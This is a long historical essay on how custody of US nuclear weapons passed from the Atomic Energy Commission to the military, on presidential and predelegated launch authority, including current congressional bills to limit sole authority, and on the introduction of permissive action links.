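The Eisenhower administration reopened the question within weeks of taking office. In March 1953 Robert Cutler, who ran the National Security Council's staff, sent the Pentagon the AEC's plan for handing over the stockpile in an emergency. The AEC estimated that an order would reach the storage plant twelve minutes after the president acted. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that this seemed to assume ideal conditions, and that in a real emergency officials would have to notify many people in widely scattered places before the weapons could change hands at each site.

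Kyes wanted the military to have all the finished weapons from the start. The Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, a statement from that spring, argued that atomic weapons were "not basically different" from others, since each was one element of a larger system that the armed forces had to operate as a whole. It said that two agencies running the same storage sites duplicated each other's work and had to negotiate at every level, and that the problem would get worse as the stockpile grew and came to include missiles, rockets and shells as well as bombs. It also objected that coordinating with the AEC showed war plans to people who had no need to see them.

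Forrestal had made much the same case in 1948. Since then, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, the Soviet Union had acquired both a stockpile and the means to deliver it. A surprise atomic attack had become a real possibility, and the United States would have less time to respond.

According to the National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1953), the acting secretaries of state and defense agreed in May to recommend the transfer of all completed weapons. The council postponed its meeting on the matter, and on 20 June Eisenhower approved a narrower request for capsules to match the assemblies already overseas, in places where the United States could decide alone. In practice this meant Guam and the carriers. The Joint Chiefs had called a similar step untimely in 1951.

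In 1954 the United States obtained authority to keep complete weapons in Britain and Morocco, and then in West Germany. By the middle of that year the military had 167 weapons. It had gained most of them because they were abroad, where the AEC had never been equipped to keep custody. In September the Joint Chiefs asked to store weapons at operating bases inside the United States as well, so that bombers, air defense units and anti-submarine forces would have them nearby. Eisenhower agreed on 1 December 1954 that weapons should go to bases at home and abroad "to the extent required by military readiness," and that the armed forces should have custody of them there.

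Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson thought the American public, the allies and the Soviet Union might dislike the military controlling so many weapons. He wanted to time the transfers to limit that reaction, but he did not think it justified lower readiness. The first schedule covered 22 air force bases, with naval bases, anti-aircraft missile sites and fighter bases to follow. By mid-1955 the military's share had risen from 10 percent to 34 percent, the largest one-year increase in the table.

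That June the Joint Chiefs proposed dispersing about three-quarters of the stockpile over the following year. Their commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war, and could not count on more arriving in time. The Joint Chiefs also argued that weapons spread over many bases would be harder for an enemy to destroy than weapons in a few central stores. Keeping the weapons in a few well-guarded depots had made civilian custody easy to run, but it became dangerous once the Soviet Union could bomb those depots.

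### The exception for the largest weapons

Eisenhower approved most of the plan in August 1955 but made an exception for weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about thirty times that of the Nagasaki bomb. These could go to military bases and ships, but the AEC would keep custody of them.

The AEC therefore had to send a small detachment of civilians to each base concerned. These custodians kept the capsules in AEC-controlled rooms or stayed with them, and nobody could put a capsule into a bomb unless a custodian agreed and was present. The armed forces could load bombs without capsules onto aircraft for an inspection or exercise. If the head of continental air defense or of another major command judged that there was an emergency, crews could also load these bombs and fly them to safety, but they would have to land and have the capsules installed before they could strike.

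Wilson complained about this to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, in April 1956. He wrote that dual custody served no real purpose and that the two agencies should abandon it as soon as practicable. He also pointed out that a civilian aboard a warship, however good his cover story, might reveal what the ship was carrying. But he understood that the AEC felt strongly about dual custody, so he asked only for changes to the procedures.

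As a compromise, the AEC agreed in June to withdraw its civilians from ships, vehicles and aircraft and let designated military officers act as custodians on its behalf. From February 1957 the same rule applied at every base holding these weapons. The captain of a ship or the commander of a bomber base now had custody of the largest weapons for the AEC and answered to it for them. The AEC kept legal custody, but it no longer had its own staff on site to control the crews' access to the bombs. If the table follows legal custody, as its headings suggest, it understates how many weapons the military physically held in 1957 and 1958.

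Eisenhower had meanwhile weakened the AEC's hold on the weapons still in its stores. A practice alert in June 1955 had shown serious delays in authorizing their release and notifying the custodians. In April 1956 he approved a rule that all finished weapons would pass to the military automatically in a defense emergency. The head of continental air defense and the commanders of the other major commands could each declare one without asking the president first. The rule covered only possession, and Eisenhower was issuing separate instructions on authority to use the weapons. But it removed one of the main safeguards that civilian custody had offered in 1948, when only the president could order the release of bombs from AEC custody.

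A revision in March 1960 partly reversed this. A declared emergency was no longer enough to release the AEC's weapons. The Joint Chiefs or a higher authority had to order the transfer, and the custodian would hand over the weapons after receiving a signed certificate with the right code word.

### From 1959 to the last transfer

In 1958 Donald Quarles, by then the deputy secretary of defense, pressed the AEC to give up the largest weapons too. This time it agreed. Eisenhower approved the change in January 1959 and ordered the transfer on 26 February. The armed forces now had full custody of every weapon dispersed to them, whatever its yield. The AEC kept only weapons from the Joint Chiefs' general reserve, at storage sites in the United States.

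Eisenhower personally reviewed and signed each authorization. His office kept the numbers of weapons on a separate sheet from the text so that few people saw both. He signed the last authorization four days before he left office.

The AEC kept a shrinking share of the weapons for another six years. Under the plan for 1965 and 1966, it held 1,800 weapons, about 6 percent of the stockpile, and its custodians were working at military-run sites. In July 1966 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, proposed handing over the rest, which would remove the need for 36 staff positions and save $293,000 a year. The two agencies spent several months on the wording, mainly because the Department of Defense did not want the order to endorse the AEC's account of its continuing responsibilities. President Lyndon Johnson directed the transfer in February 1967, and both sides had signed the new stockpile agreement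 by 20 March.

### What drove the change

Wellerstein identifies three causes: the strategic situation became more dangerous, the AEC fought less hard, and the weapons changed. He regards these causes as intertwined, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but the order of events helps.

The Soviet threat best explains why presidents were willing to give the military custody of the weapons. Almost four years after the first Soviet test, however, the American military still held only 1 percent of the stockpile. Its share began to climb when Soviet forces could plausibly strike first, and missiles strengthened the case for military custody. When a bomb took a trained team a day or more to assemble, there was time for a civilian to unlock the store. Missiles in silos and submarines cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes, which the Department of Defense history gives as a reason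 for the final transfer.

The AEC's resistance weakened early. Lilienthal had defended custody partly because he believed that an agency's habits in its first years determine what it can do later. Wellerstein suggests that Lilienthal's successors either thought the fight mattered less or trusted the military more. Dean's remark about an empty concept fits the first explanation. The AEC had never hired enough people to look after the bombs itself, so each year that soldiers did the work left it with less control to defend. Still, in 1956 the AEC under Strauss cared enough to keep its legal claim to the largest weapons, and it gave that up only when it had little practical control left.

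The number of weapons probably deserves more weight than Wellerstein gives it. A civilian agency could keep 56 bombs in a few depots. To keep 12,000 at bases and on ships around the world, it had to either build a large force of its own or appoint military officers as its agents, and it did the latter. In Congress in February 1960, Representative Chet Holifield, a longtime defender of civilian control, blamed the erosion of that control partly on "a gradual step-by-step surrender" to military pressure and partly on the growing number and variety of weapons.

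People often say that separate custody had to end because weapon design changed. Crews could insert the capsule into bombs such as the Mark 5 in flight, so it was practical to store the capsule apart from the rest of the bomb. A sealed-pit weapon had its core built in, so civilians could no longer keep the nuclear part in one building while soldiers kept the rest in another. To keep custody, civilians would have had to hold the entire weapon, and if it was the warhead of a missile on alert, they would have had to hold it on the launcher.

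Wellerstein argues that the new designs were partly a result of the shift in custody as well as a cause of it, because the designers could have built weapons to suit civilian custody if that had been the priority. The dates support him. Truman accepted the new principle in 1952 and Eisenhower began sending out capsules in 1953, when the bombs still had removable capsules. The 1952 paper also left it to the Department of Defense to state the military characteristics it wanted in new weapons. The department wanted weapons ready at short notice, so it had little reason to ask for a part that someone else could withhold.

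A separate custodian was still possible in some cases with sealed-pit weapons. Around 1960, American detachments in Europe kept the arming plugs of these weapons away from allied crews until an order came. This worked for artillery and short-range missiles, whose crews could expect hours of warning. For Thor and Jupiter, the longer-range missiles in Europe, the Department of Defense said that removing a vital part would delay the launch too much, and it relied instead on an American custodian's control of the launch.

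## Who could order a nuclear strike, and who could do so in the president's absence?

Truman established that the decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to the president. Eisenhower then had to provide for a war in which nobody could reach the president, so he gave some commanders authority in advance. By the end of 1959, the American commanders in Europe and the Atlantic and the head of the Strategic Air Command had nuclear weapons in their custody and secret instructions on when they could use them without asking the president.

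### Truman reserves the decision

Truman had less to do with ordering the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki than people often suppose. Secretary of War Stimson approved the strike order on 25 July 1945, and Truman never approved it in writing. General Groves, who wrote the order, later called the president's part "noninterference." Under an agreement signed at Quebec in 1943, the United States also needed Britain's consent before using the bomb on another country.

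On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Groves told General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that another bomb could be dropped in about a week. Marshall replied that it was "not to be released upon Japan without express authority from the President." Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. *The President and the Bomb* dates presidential control from the 10 August order. That dating is sound because the military now had to wait for Truman's approval, whereas before it could go ahead unless he objected.

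The order covered one war, which ended within days. In early 1946 General Vandenberg, planning a future atomic strike force, wrote that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the targets and times. In a memorandum of May 1948, Royall left open whether the Joint Chiefs might decide, but he gave a practical reason for settling the matter: in a sudden attack there would be no time to work out who was in charge. The State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

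That September, a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, left the decision to use atomic bombs to the president, to make "when he considers such decision to be required," and set no conditions on it. The paper advised against deciding anything else for the time being, including whether the country would use atomic bombs in a future war and in what circumstances. It warned that deciding before the circumstances were known "could invite disaster," and that the Soviet Union would hear of any debate and conclude that the United States might hold back. Wellerstein describes Truman's approval of the paper as tacit.

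On 30 November 1950, after Truman had told reporters that the use of the bomb in Korea was under consideration, the White House mistakenly claimed that a law gave the president the power to order a nuclear strike. His staff wanted to make clear that General Douglas MacArthur, the commander there, could not order one himself. In a newspaper report from that day, Papers Past's *Truman's Statement Clarified*, a spokesman pointed out that the bombs were legally in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission. That was true, but custody was a weak basis for the rule, since Truman released nine complete bombs to the air force only months later. People now usually base the president's authority on his constitutional role as commander in chief. According to *The President and the Bomb*, that argument appeared only later, and the policy rested on directives.

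The "Agreed Concepts" paper of 1952 provided that if the president decided to use atomic weapons, he would authorize the secretary of defense to use them, on whatever conditions the president chose, and it gave the secretary no veto.

### Eisenhower gives the authority in advance

These arrangements depended on the president being alive and within reach. A Soviet attack on Washington might kill him or cut his communications, and if nobody else could order a response, the United States might be unable to retaliate. Eisenhower therefore gave others authority in advance to order a nuclear response, a practice called predelegation.

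Eisenhower first gave advance authority for air defense. On 19 April 1956 he authorized the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States, and detailed procedures followed in December. He thought it "a very much less serious matter" to give advance authority for weapons that would explode far from civilians, against specific military targets.

Authorization to respond to other kinds of attack took longer. Eisenhower had asked the State and Defense departments for a general policy in March 1956. *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarizes a February 1957 draft of the policy, which covered hostile attacks almost anywhere but ruled out a nuclear response to minor ones. Commanders were to use only the size and number of weapons they needed, on necessary military targets, and to report to the president immediately. He approved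 the policy on 22 May 1957. Officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared versions for individual commanders in about December 1959. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed the head of the Strategic Air Command to "expend" nuclear weapons only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a successor. He had to make sure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation." The authority ended as soon as contact with the president became possible again. If the United States suffered a nuclear attack, he could retaliate against the enemy identified as responsible. Before striking from an ally's territory, he had to take account of any agreement with its government.

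The Atlantic commander's version dealt with the hardest practical problem, which was how an officer at sea or overseas could know that the United States had been attacked. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, he had to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and be ready to use them all. He could assume that an attack had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible.

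This procedure treated silence as evidence of an attack. Eisenhower had wanted it to be very clear that a commander "knew in fact" that a nuclear attack had taken place, but a commander who inferred one from dead radio circuits would not know for certain. To allow for mistakes, the commander had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

In September 1964, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarized the rules for Johnson. They were essentially the same as in 1959. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents, released Bundy's summary in 1998. The summary separates the three situations below.

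| Attack | Duty to consult first | Permitted nuclear response |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threatening the United States | None | Against the attackers, in the upper atmosphere or at sea |
| Major attack on US forces abroad | "Every effort" to reach the president that was consistent with preserving the command | Against the attacking forces, but not Soviet territory |
| Strategic attack on the United States | The same | Retaliation, including against Soviet territory |

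The second row left commanders the most room for judgment. An attack counted as major if Soviet or Chinese forces evidently meant to leave large American units "militarily ineffective," and it did not have to be nuclear. Burr, the National Security Archive's nuclear specialist, gives the example of a Soviet army overrunning American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons (*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, 2001). If the commander in Europe could not get a decision from the president in time, he could have used nuclear weapons first. This was consistent with NATO's plans at the time, which called for using them early.

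The ban on striking Soviet territory was meant to stop a battle in Europe from setting off a general nuclear war. Its success would have depended on the Soviet Union, whose leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

### Eisenhower's worry, and the Pacific

Eisenhower trusted the few senior commanders he had chosen and worried more that the authority would spread beyond them. In June 1958 he told officials that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out," though he admitted that the need for speed might require "greater delegation." That December he raised the case of the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. He did not want senior commanders to pass their authority to someone at that level without his specific approval.

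He also went over the wording himself. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that the instructions must not risk "giving license" to use nuclear weapons, and asked Gates to meet the commanders to make sure they all understood them the same way. Only six or seven officers would read the text, and each would certify that he had shown it to nobody. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected it to leak. Allied governments might then try to restrict the weapons on their soil or expel American forces.

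This secrecy meant that if an attack killed both the president and the commander, the commander's deputy might not know that the authority to order a strike existed. A commander worried about this had a reason to tell his subordinates about the authority, and perhaps to give it to them too.

Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as an analyst at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that the Pacific commander had passed his authority to subordinates by about 1960. Ellsberg was in a good position to find out, but his account is one man's recollection, made public long afterward. The instructions from that period are too heavily censored to confirm it or rule it out.

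The documents are clearer for 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) contains new instructions that the Pentagon sent that November to four commanders, including the one in the Pacific, with arrangements for passing on their "personal authority" if they were unavailable. By then, Washington itself had arranged for someone below the Pacific commander to act in his place. This makes Ellsberg's story more plausible, since it shows that officials recognized the same problem. But naming a stand-in for a missing commander gives subordinates much less power than letting them decide for themselves while he is alive, and it is not evidence that anyone gave them that power without permission in the 1950s.

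### Kennedy and Johnson keep the instructions

Bundy warned Kennedy about predelegation on 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration. He wrote that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Soviet military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy did not change the predelegation instructions, which stayed in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

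In January 1963 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, told colleagues that predelegation was not in the national interest. He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) suggests that the Cuban crisis may have influenced him, since the air force had test-fired a long-range missile during it. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's predelegation instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as the original. No released document explains why McNamara changed his mind. He may have had no better alternative, because ending predelegation would have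 brought back the danger that killing the president would prevent retaliation.

Officials were also vague about who came after the president. According to an aide's notes from Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964, the vice president was next, and if there was none, "the power is in McNamara's hands." The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy. By law the speaker of the House came next, ahead of any cabinet member, but the order in the notes followed the military chain of command, which ran from the president to the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara.

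The policy nearly became public that autumn, when Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent in the election, spoke about the authority commanders already had. Johnson denied that they had any. On 22 September, Bundy advised him to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct his denial.

In October 1968 President Johnson changed the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. At a White House meeting on the 14th, Clark Clifford, the new secretary of defense, explained that the old orders called for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the United States came under attack (National Security Archive, 1968). This applied whichever country had attacked, even if the attack was small or accidental. Under the new orders, commanders could make a limited response against the right country, and would answer a conventional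 attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said the old arrangement "was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs all agreed to the change, and Johnson approved it the next day.

Clifford's description does not fit easily with the 1959 instructions, under which a commander could retaliate only against the enemy responsible. The 1964 revision may have dropped that limit. Or commanders may have had the authority to strike one country but no suitable plan for doing so. The first unified American war plan, drawn up in 1960, called for a massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc and China, and General David Shoup of the Marine Corps objected that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing. Later plans let the president spare a country, but the 1964 instructions apparently did not tell commanders to do so in his absence. If that is the explanation, Eisenhower's limit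 on their authority offered little protection in practice.

The record is thin after 1968. Johnson's staff passed the file to Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, but the available papers do not show what President Nixon did with it. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, concluded that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. Whether any form of it survives is still secret. Plans to protect the president's legal successors in an emergency may have replaced it.

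For most of this time the public did not know that presidents had delegated this authority in advance. The historian David Rosenberg mentioned the instructions in a 1983 article, which Burr thinks was perhaps the first published reference to them. The first documents came out in March 1998, and the National Security Archive published Eisenhower's instructions, with parts still censored, in May 2001. That was more than forty years after Eisenhower signed the authorization and 37 years after Johnson denied that any such authorization existed.

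### The president alone

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president still has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, and neither military leaders nor Congress can overrule the order. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications.

Officers must obey only legal orders, and the law of armed conflict requires a strike to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish military targets from civilians. An officer who thought a strike failed these tests could refuse to carry it out. This is a weak safeguard because it depends on individual officers defying the president, perhaps within minutes and with little information about the reasons for the order.

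Sole authority began as a protection against generals who might be too ready to use the bomb, and it still keeps the decision with an elected civilian. The other main argument for it is speed. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that a missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Detecting and confirming the attack takes up part of that time, leaving the president only a few minutes. If the president had to spend those minutes getting a second person's approval, an enemy might doubt that the United States would respond. Allies who rely on American nuclear protection also want the United States to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first.

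The argument from speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way. Even then, American forces could survive a first attack and respond later, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the president does not have to launch before the missiles land. Speed is a much weaker argument for sole authority over a first strike, when the president usually chooses the moment and could consult others. Eisenhower's instructions also suggest that retaliation need not depend on one person, although he extended the authority to generals rather than to other elected officials.

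Critics mostly worry about the president. In *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) points to Kennedy's strong pain medication, Nixon's drinking and Donald Trump's flippant remarks about nuclear use. Knight-Boyle also raises three objections that would apply even to a calm and sober president: extreme time pressure makes clear thinking difficult for anyone, giving one person such power conflicts with democracy, and the system puts an unfair legal and moral burden on the officers who receive the order.

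The historical record is somewhat more reassuring. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by Kos for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, examines each president's experience with the system. Most were horrified by the war plans they inherited, and although many made nuclear threats, they tried to avoid carrying them out. They consulted advisers but did not always follow the advice. No president since Truman has used a nuclear weapon, which counts in favor of the system. But there have been few presidents and fewer serious crises, and a single use would outweigh all of that restraint.

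The war with Iran in 2026 made the issue more urgent. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*, reported that by early November more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

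Congress already has two kinds of bill before it. Senator Edward Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would bar spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have promoted versions of this bill since 2016, when Barack Obama was president, so it did not begin as a measure against Trump.

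The bill leaves the president free to retaliate once the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs confirm that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. It is unclear whether missiles still in flight would count as a strike. If they would not, the bill would also forbid launching on warning of an attack, a much larger change than its title suggests.

The other bill, proposed by Representative Scott Peters and summarized in his office's *HR 3564 "Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025"*, would involve the secretary of defense instead of Congress as a whole. The secretary would have to certify to congressional leaders that a first strike was valid and legal. This would be quicker than a declaration of war but a weaker check, because the president appoints the secretary and can dismiss one who refuses.

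Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but sees little chance that Congress will restrict it in the current political climate. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

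## Could coded locks replace a civilian custodian?

By 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission no longer had its own custodians at the bases and on the ships where the armed forces kept nuclear weapons. In Europe some of those weapons were aboard allied aircraft and missiles, guarded by a few American soldiers. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy coded locks for the nuclear weapons in NATO commands. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

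### American weapons on allied aircraft

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did not allow foreign governments to possess American nuclear weapons. In December 1957 Secretary of State Dulles offered to station warheads in Europe for allied forces "under U.S. custody," and to release them to NATO's commander if war broke out. The act did not mention custody. According to the Department of Defense history (copy posted by the Nautilus Institute, 2015), NATO's military headquarters took the word to mean that nobody could gain unauthorized access to a weapon except by force, but did not specify how much force.

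In 1958 the Defense Department assured Congress that nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles meant to carry them. But in January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, decided to keep allied strike forces on alert with complete weapons aboard. The State Department tried to send an official to typical sites to see how this worked in practice, but he got only as far as Paris because Norstad objected, according to a memorandum at the National Security Archive.

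In November and December 1960, a group of members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, according to a State Department summary at the National Security Archive. *Assuring control of nuclear weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987) contains the best-known account of the tour, which the computer scientist Steven Bellovin quotes in his history of PALs on the Columbia University website. On runways in Germany and Turkey, the visitors saw aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, and Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb.

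The account acknowledges that some details of the tour are hazy, but the committee's chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, confirmed the general picture in a closed hearing in September 1962. He said that, for all practical purposes, friendly nations had custody of the weapons and the United States had only "token custody" (transcript at the National Security Archive).

The longer-range missiles had a dual-key system. An officer of the allied missile unit had one key to the launch panel and the American custodian had the other. Launching the missile required both keys, which gave each country a veto. But the warhead was already on the missile, so American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key, as the Department of Defense history puts it.

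Holifield worried about espionage, sabotage and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt" in countries with unstable governments. In early 1961 his group told the new administration that there was serious doubt whether the alert procedures were legal. It recommended PALs on all weapons in NATO Europe.

Kennedy, too, wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law," according to the National Security Archive. General Maxwell Taylor, his military adviser, told him that a president could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or the approval of both houses of Congress (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy*). In May 1961 Kennedy let deliveries to American forces go ahead but held back further weapons for allied forces.

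It was unclear whether a lock would solve the legal problem, because the committee objected to who possessed the weapons, and an ally could possess a locked bomb. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of National Security Archive notes, summarizes a July 1961 memorandum by John Pender of the State Department. Pender pointed out that a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, although it would probably remove the main reason for doing so.

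### How a PAL works

A PAL is a coded switch that interrupts a weapon's arming circuits until someone enters the right number.

The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half. Electromechanical locks came next. Missile crews entered the code by plugging a portable device into the weapon, and crews on some aircraft could enter it from the cockpit. Later locks take codes of six or twelve digits and allow only a limited number of wrong tries. Some accept several codes, so that one message can unlock a group of weapons.

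Designers also moved the switch from the outside of the weapon to deep inside it. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California worked on making a weapon permanently useless if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown it was possible. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory.

A PAL code makes the weapon usable, and a separate authenticated message gives the crew authority to use it. According to Bellovin's Columbia University history, the codes that a president carries prove the president's identity and do not unlock any weapon. Separate safety devices, not the PAL, protect against accidents such as fires and crashes.

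### Wiesner's five programs

In 1962 Taylor visited the laboratories working on the locks and found two projects under way. Sandia was making a simple combination lock for the Jupiter missiles in Europe, which would be ready that fall. Livermore was working on a more complex system to guard against thieves, saboteurs, allies who seized a weapon, and what Taylor called a "psychotic" who tried to fire one. That system would take several years to perfect, and engineers could not add it to existing weapons. In the National Security Archive's *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962), Taylor noted that the scientists had been setting their own objectives. They needed to know which weapons to protect and who in the chain of command would keep the codes.

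Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the options in a memorandum of 29 May 1962. He listed four things a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

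Existing safeguards offered some protection against a lone individual, and no available device could fully protect a seized weapon. Wiesner asked how quickly the AEC could install the best equipment it had, and at what cost, rather than choosing a purpose for it. The memorandum in *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962) gives these estimates for five programs.

| Weapons covered | Finished by | Total cost |
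|---|---|---|
| Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The same, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
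| The same, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Wiesner considered these sums small enough for Kennedy to decide on policy grounds alone. He did not expect the locks to make the weapons less reliable, although crews could not use the weapons if the code failed to arrive. He had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a small missile that troops might take close to the front, where an enemy could most easily capture it.

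He also explained that any level of command could hold the codes. If necessary, headquarters could give them to the American custodian in the field, which would restore "the state of readiness and control that exists today." A locked weapon with its code beside it would be under much the same control as an unlocked one.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the largest program. His order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, covered all weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands," for American as well as allied forces. *NSA, Secret Memorandum from Jerome Bert Wiesner, Science Adviser to President Kennedy* (The President and the Bomb, 2018) misdates Wiesner's memorandum to 1963. The document is dated 1962, and Kennedy's order refers to it.

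Deliveries to allied forces had already resumed by then. On 1 May Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Joint Committee that the number of warheads for those forces would rise from about 500 to about 1,580 by July, and that the increase would not be delayed for the locks (National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962)). The Jupiters in Turkey still had no PALs during the Cuban missile crisis that October. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs instructed the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

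### Resistance from the services

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff maintained that everything about the custody and control of the weapons was satisfactory. After reading their paper, Pender felt that units in the field would use the weapons "when and how they see fit" without waiting for the president.

By September 1962 General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted that locks had a use where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he opposed rushing them onto weapons that only Americans handled. A lock developed in a hurry, he said, could leave the United States "disarmed in effect." He told the Joint Committee that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and that if an explosion destroyed a headquarters, American troops might be left with weapons they could not use.

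Holifield largely agreed. He said the orders to install the locks had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated," because they included weapons on American ships. The committee had asked for the locks mainly to keep weapons from foreigners and saboteurs, and was much less interested in restraining American officers.

Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, gives a more personal explanation for the resistance. Senior generals thought Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. Bellovin thinks they misread it, since the order grew out of concern about host countries and about enemy troops overrunning the bases. He may be right about how the generals saw Kennedy, but Lemnitzer's point about communications was serious whatever Lemnitzer thought of the president. The generals were also not entirely wrong about the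 order, because Wiesner's list included unauthorized use by "our own" forces. There was some reason to worry about that, since a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, later recalled fearing that Power "was not stable" and knowing that he could launch the force.

In March 1963 the government gave the NATO lock program the highest national priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*. The services eventually accepted the locks because they could then spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, without giving up control over their use. But the work went slowly. In 1974, during fighting between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many battlefield weapons had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of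 them. Fitting the rest took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

When B-1 bombers were on alert, crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff, and a separate coded switch on the aircraft prevented them from using the weapons until they received another code. The navy did not put PALs on its submarines' missiles because no foreigners handled them, there was little risk of capture, and it was hard to get a message to a submerged submarine. Launching the missiles required several keys and most of the crew. The navy added a coded control to the submarines only in the 1990s.

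### Eight zeros

In August 1963, the United States had still not decided whether to put locks on the Minuteman, its main land-based long-range missile. The Defense Department was waiting for a feasibility report, according to The President and the Bomb's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (2018). Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later said he had personally made sure the missiles got the locks.

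Bruce Blair, the specialist on nuclear command, was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the locks were installed, but the Strategic Air Command had set them all to 00000000. Under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialed in any other number. When Blair told McNamara this, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

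In January 2014, after Congress asked about the story, the Air Force replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used" to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014)).

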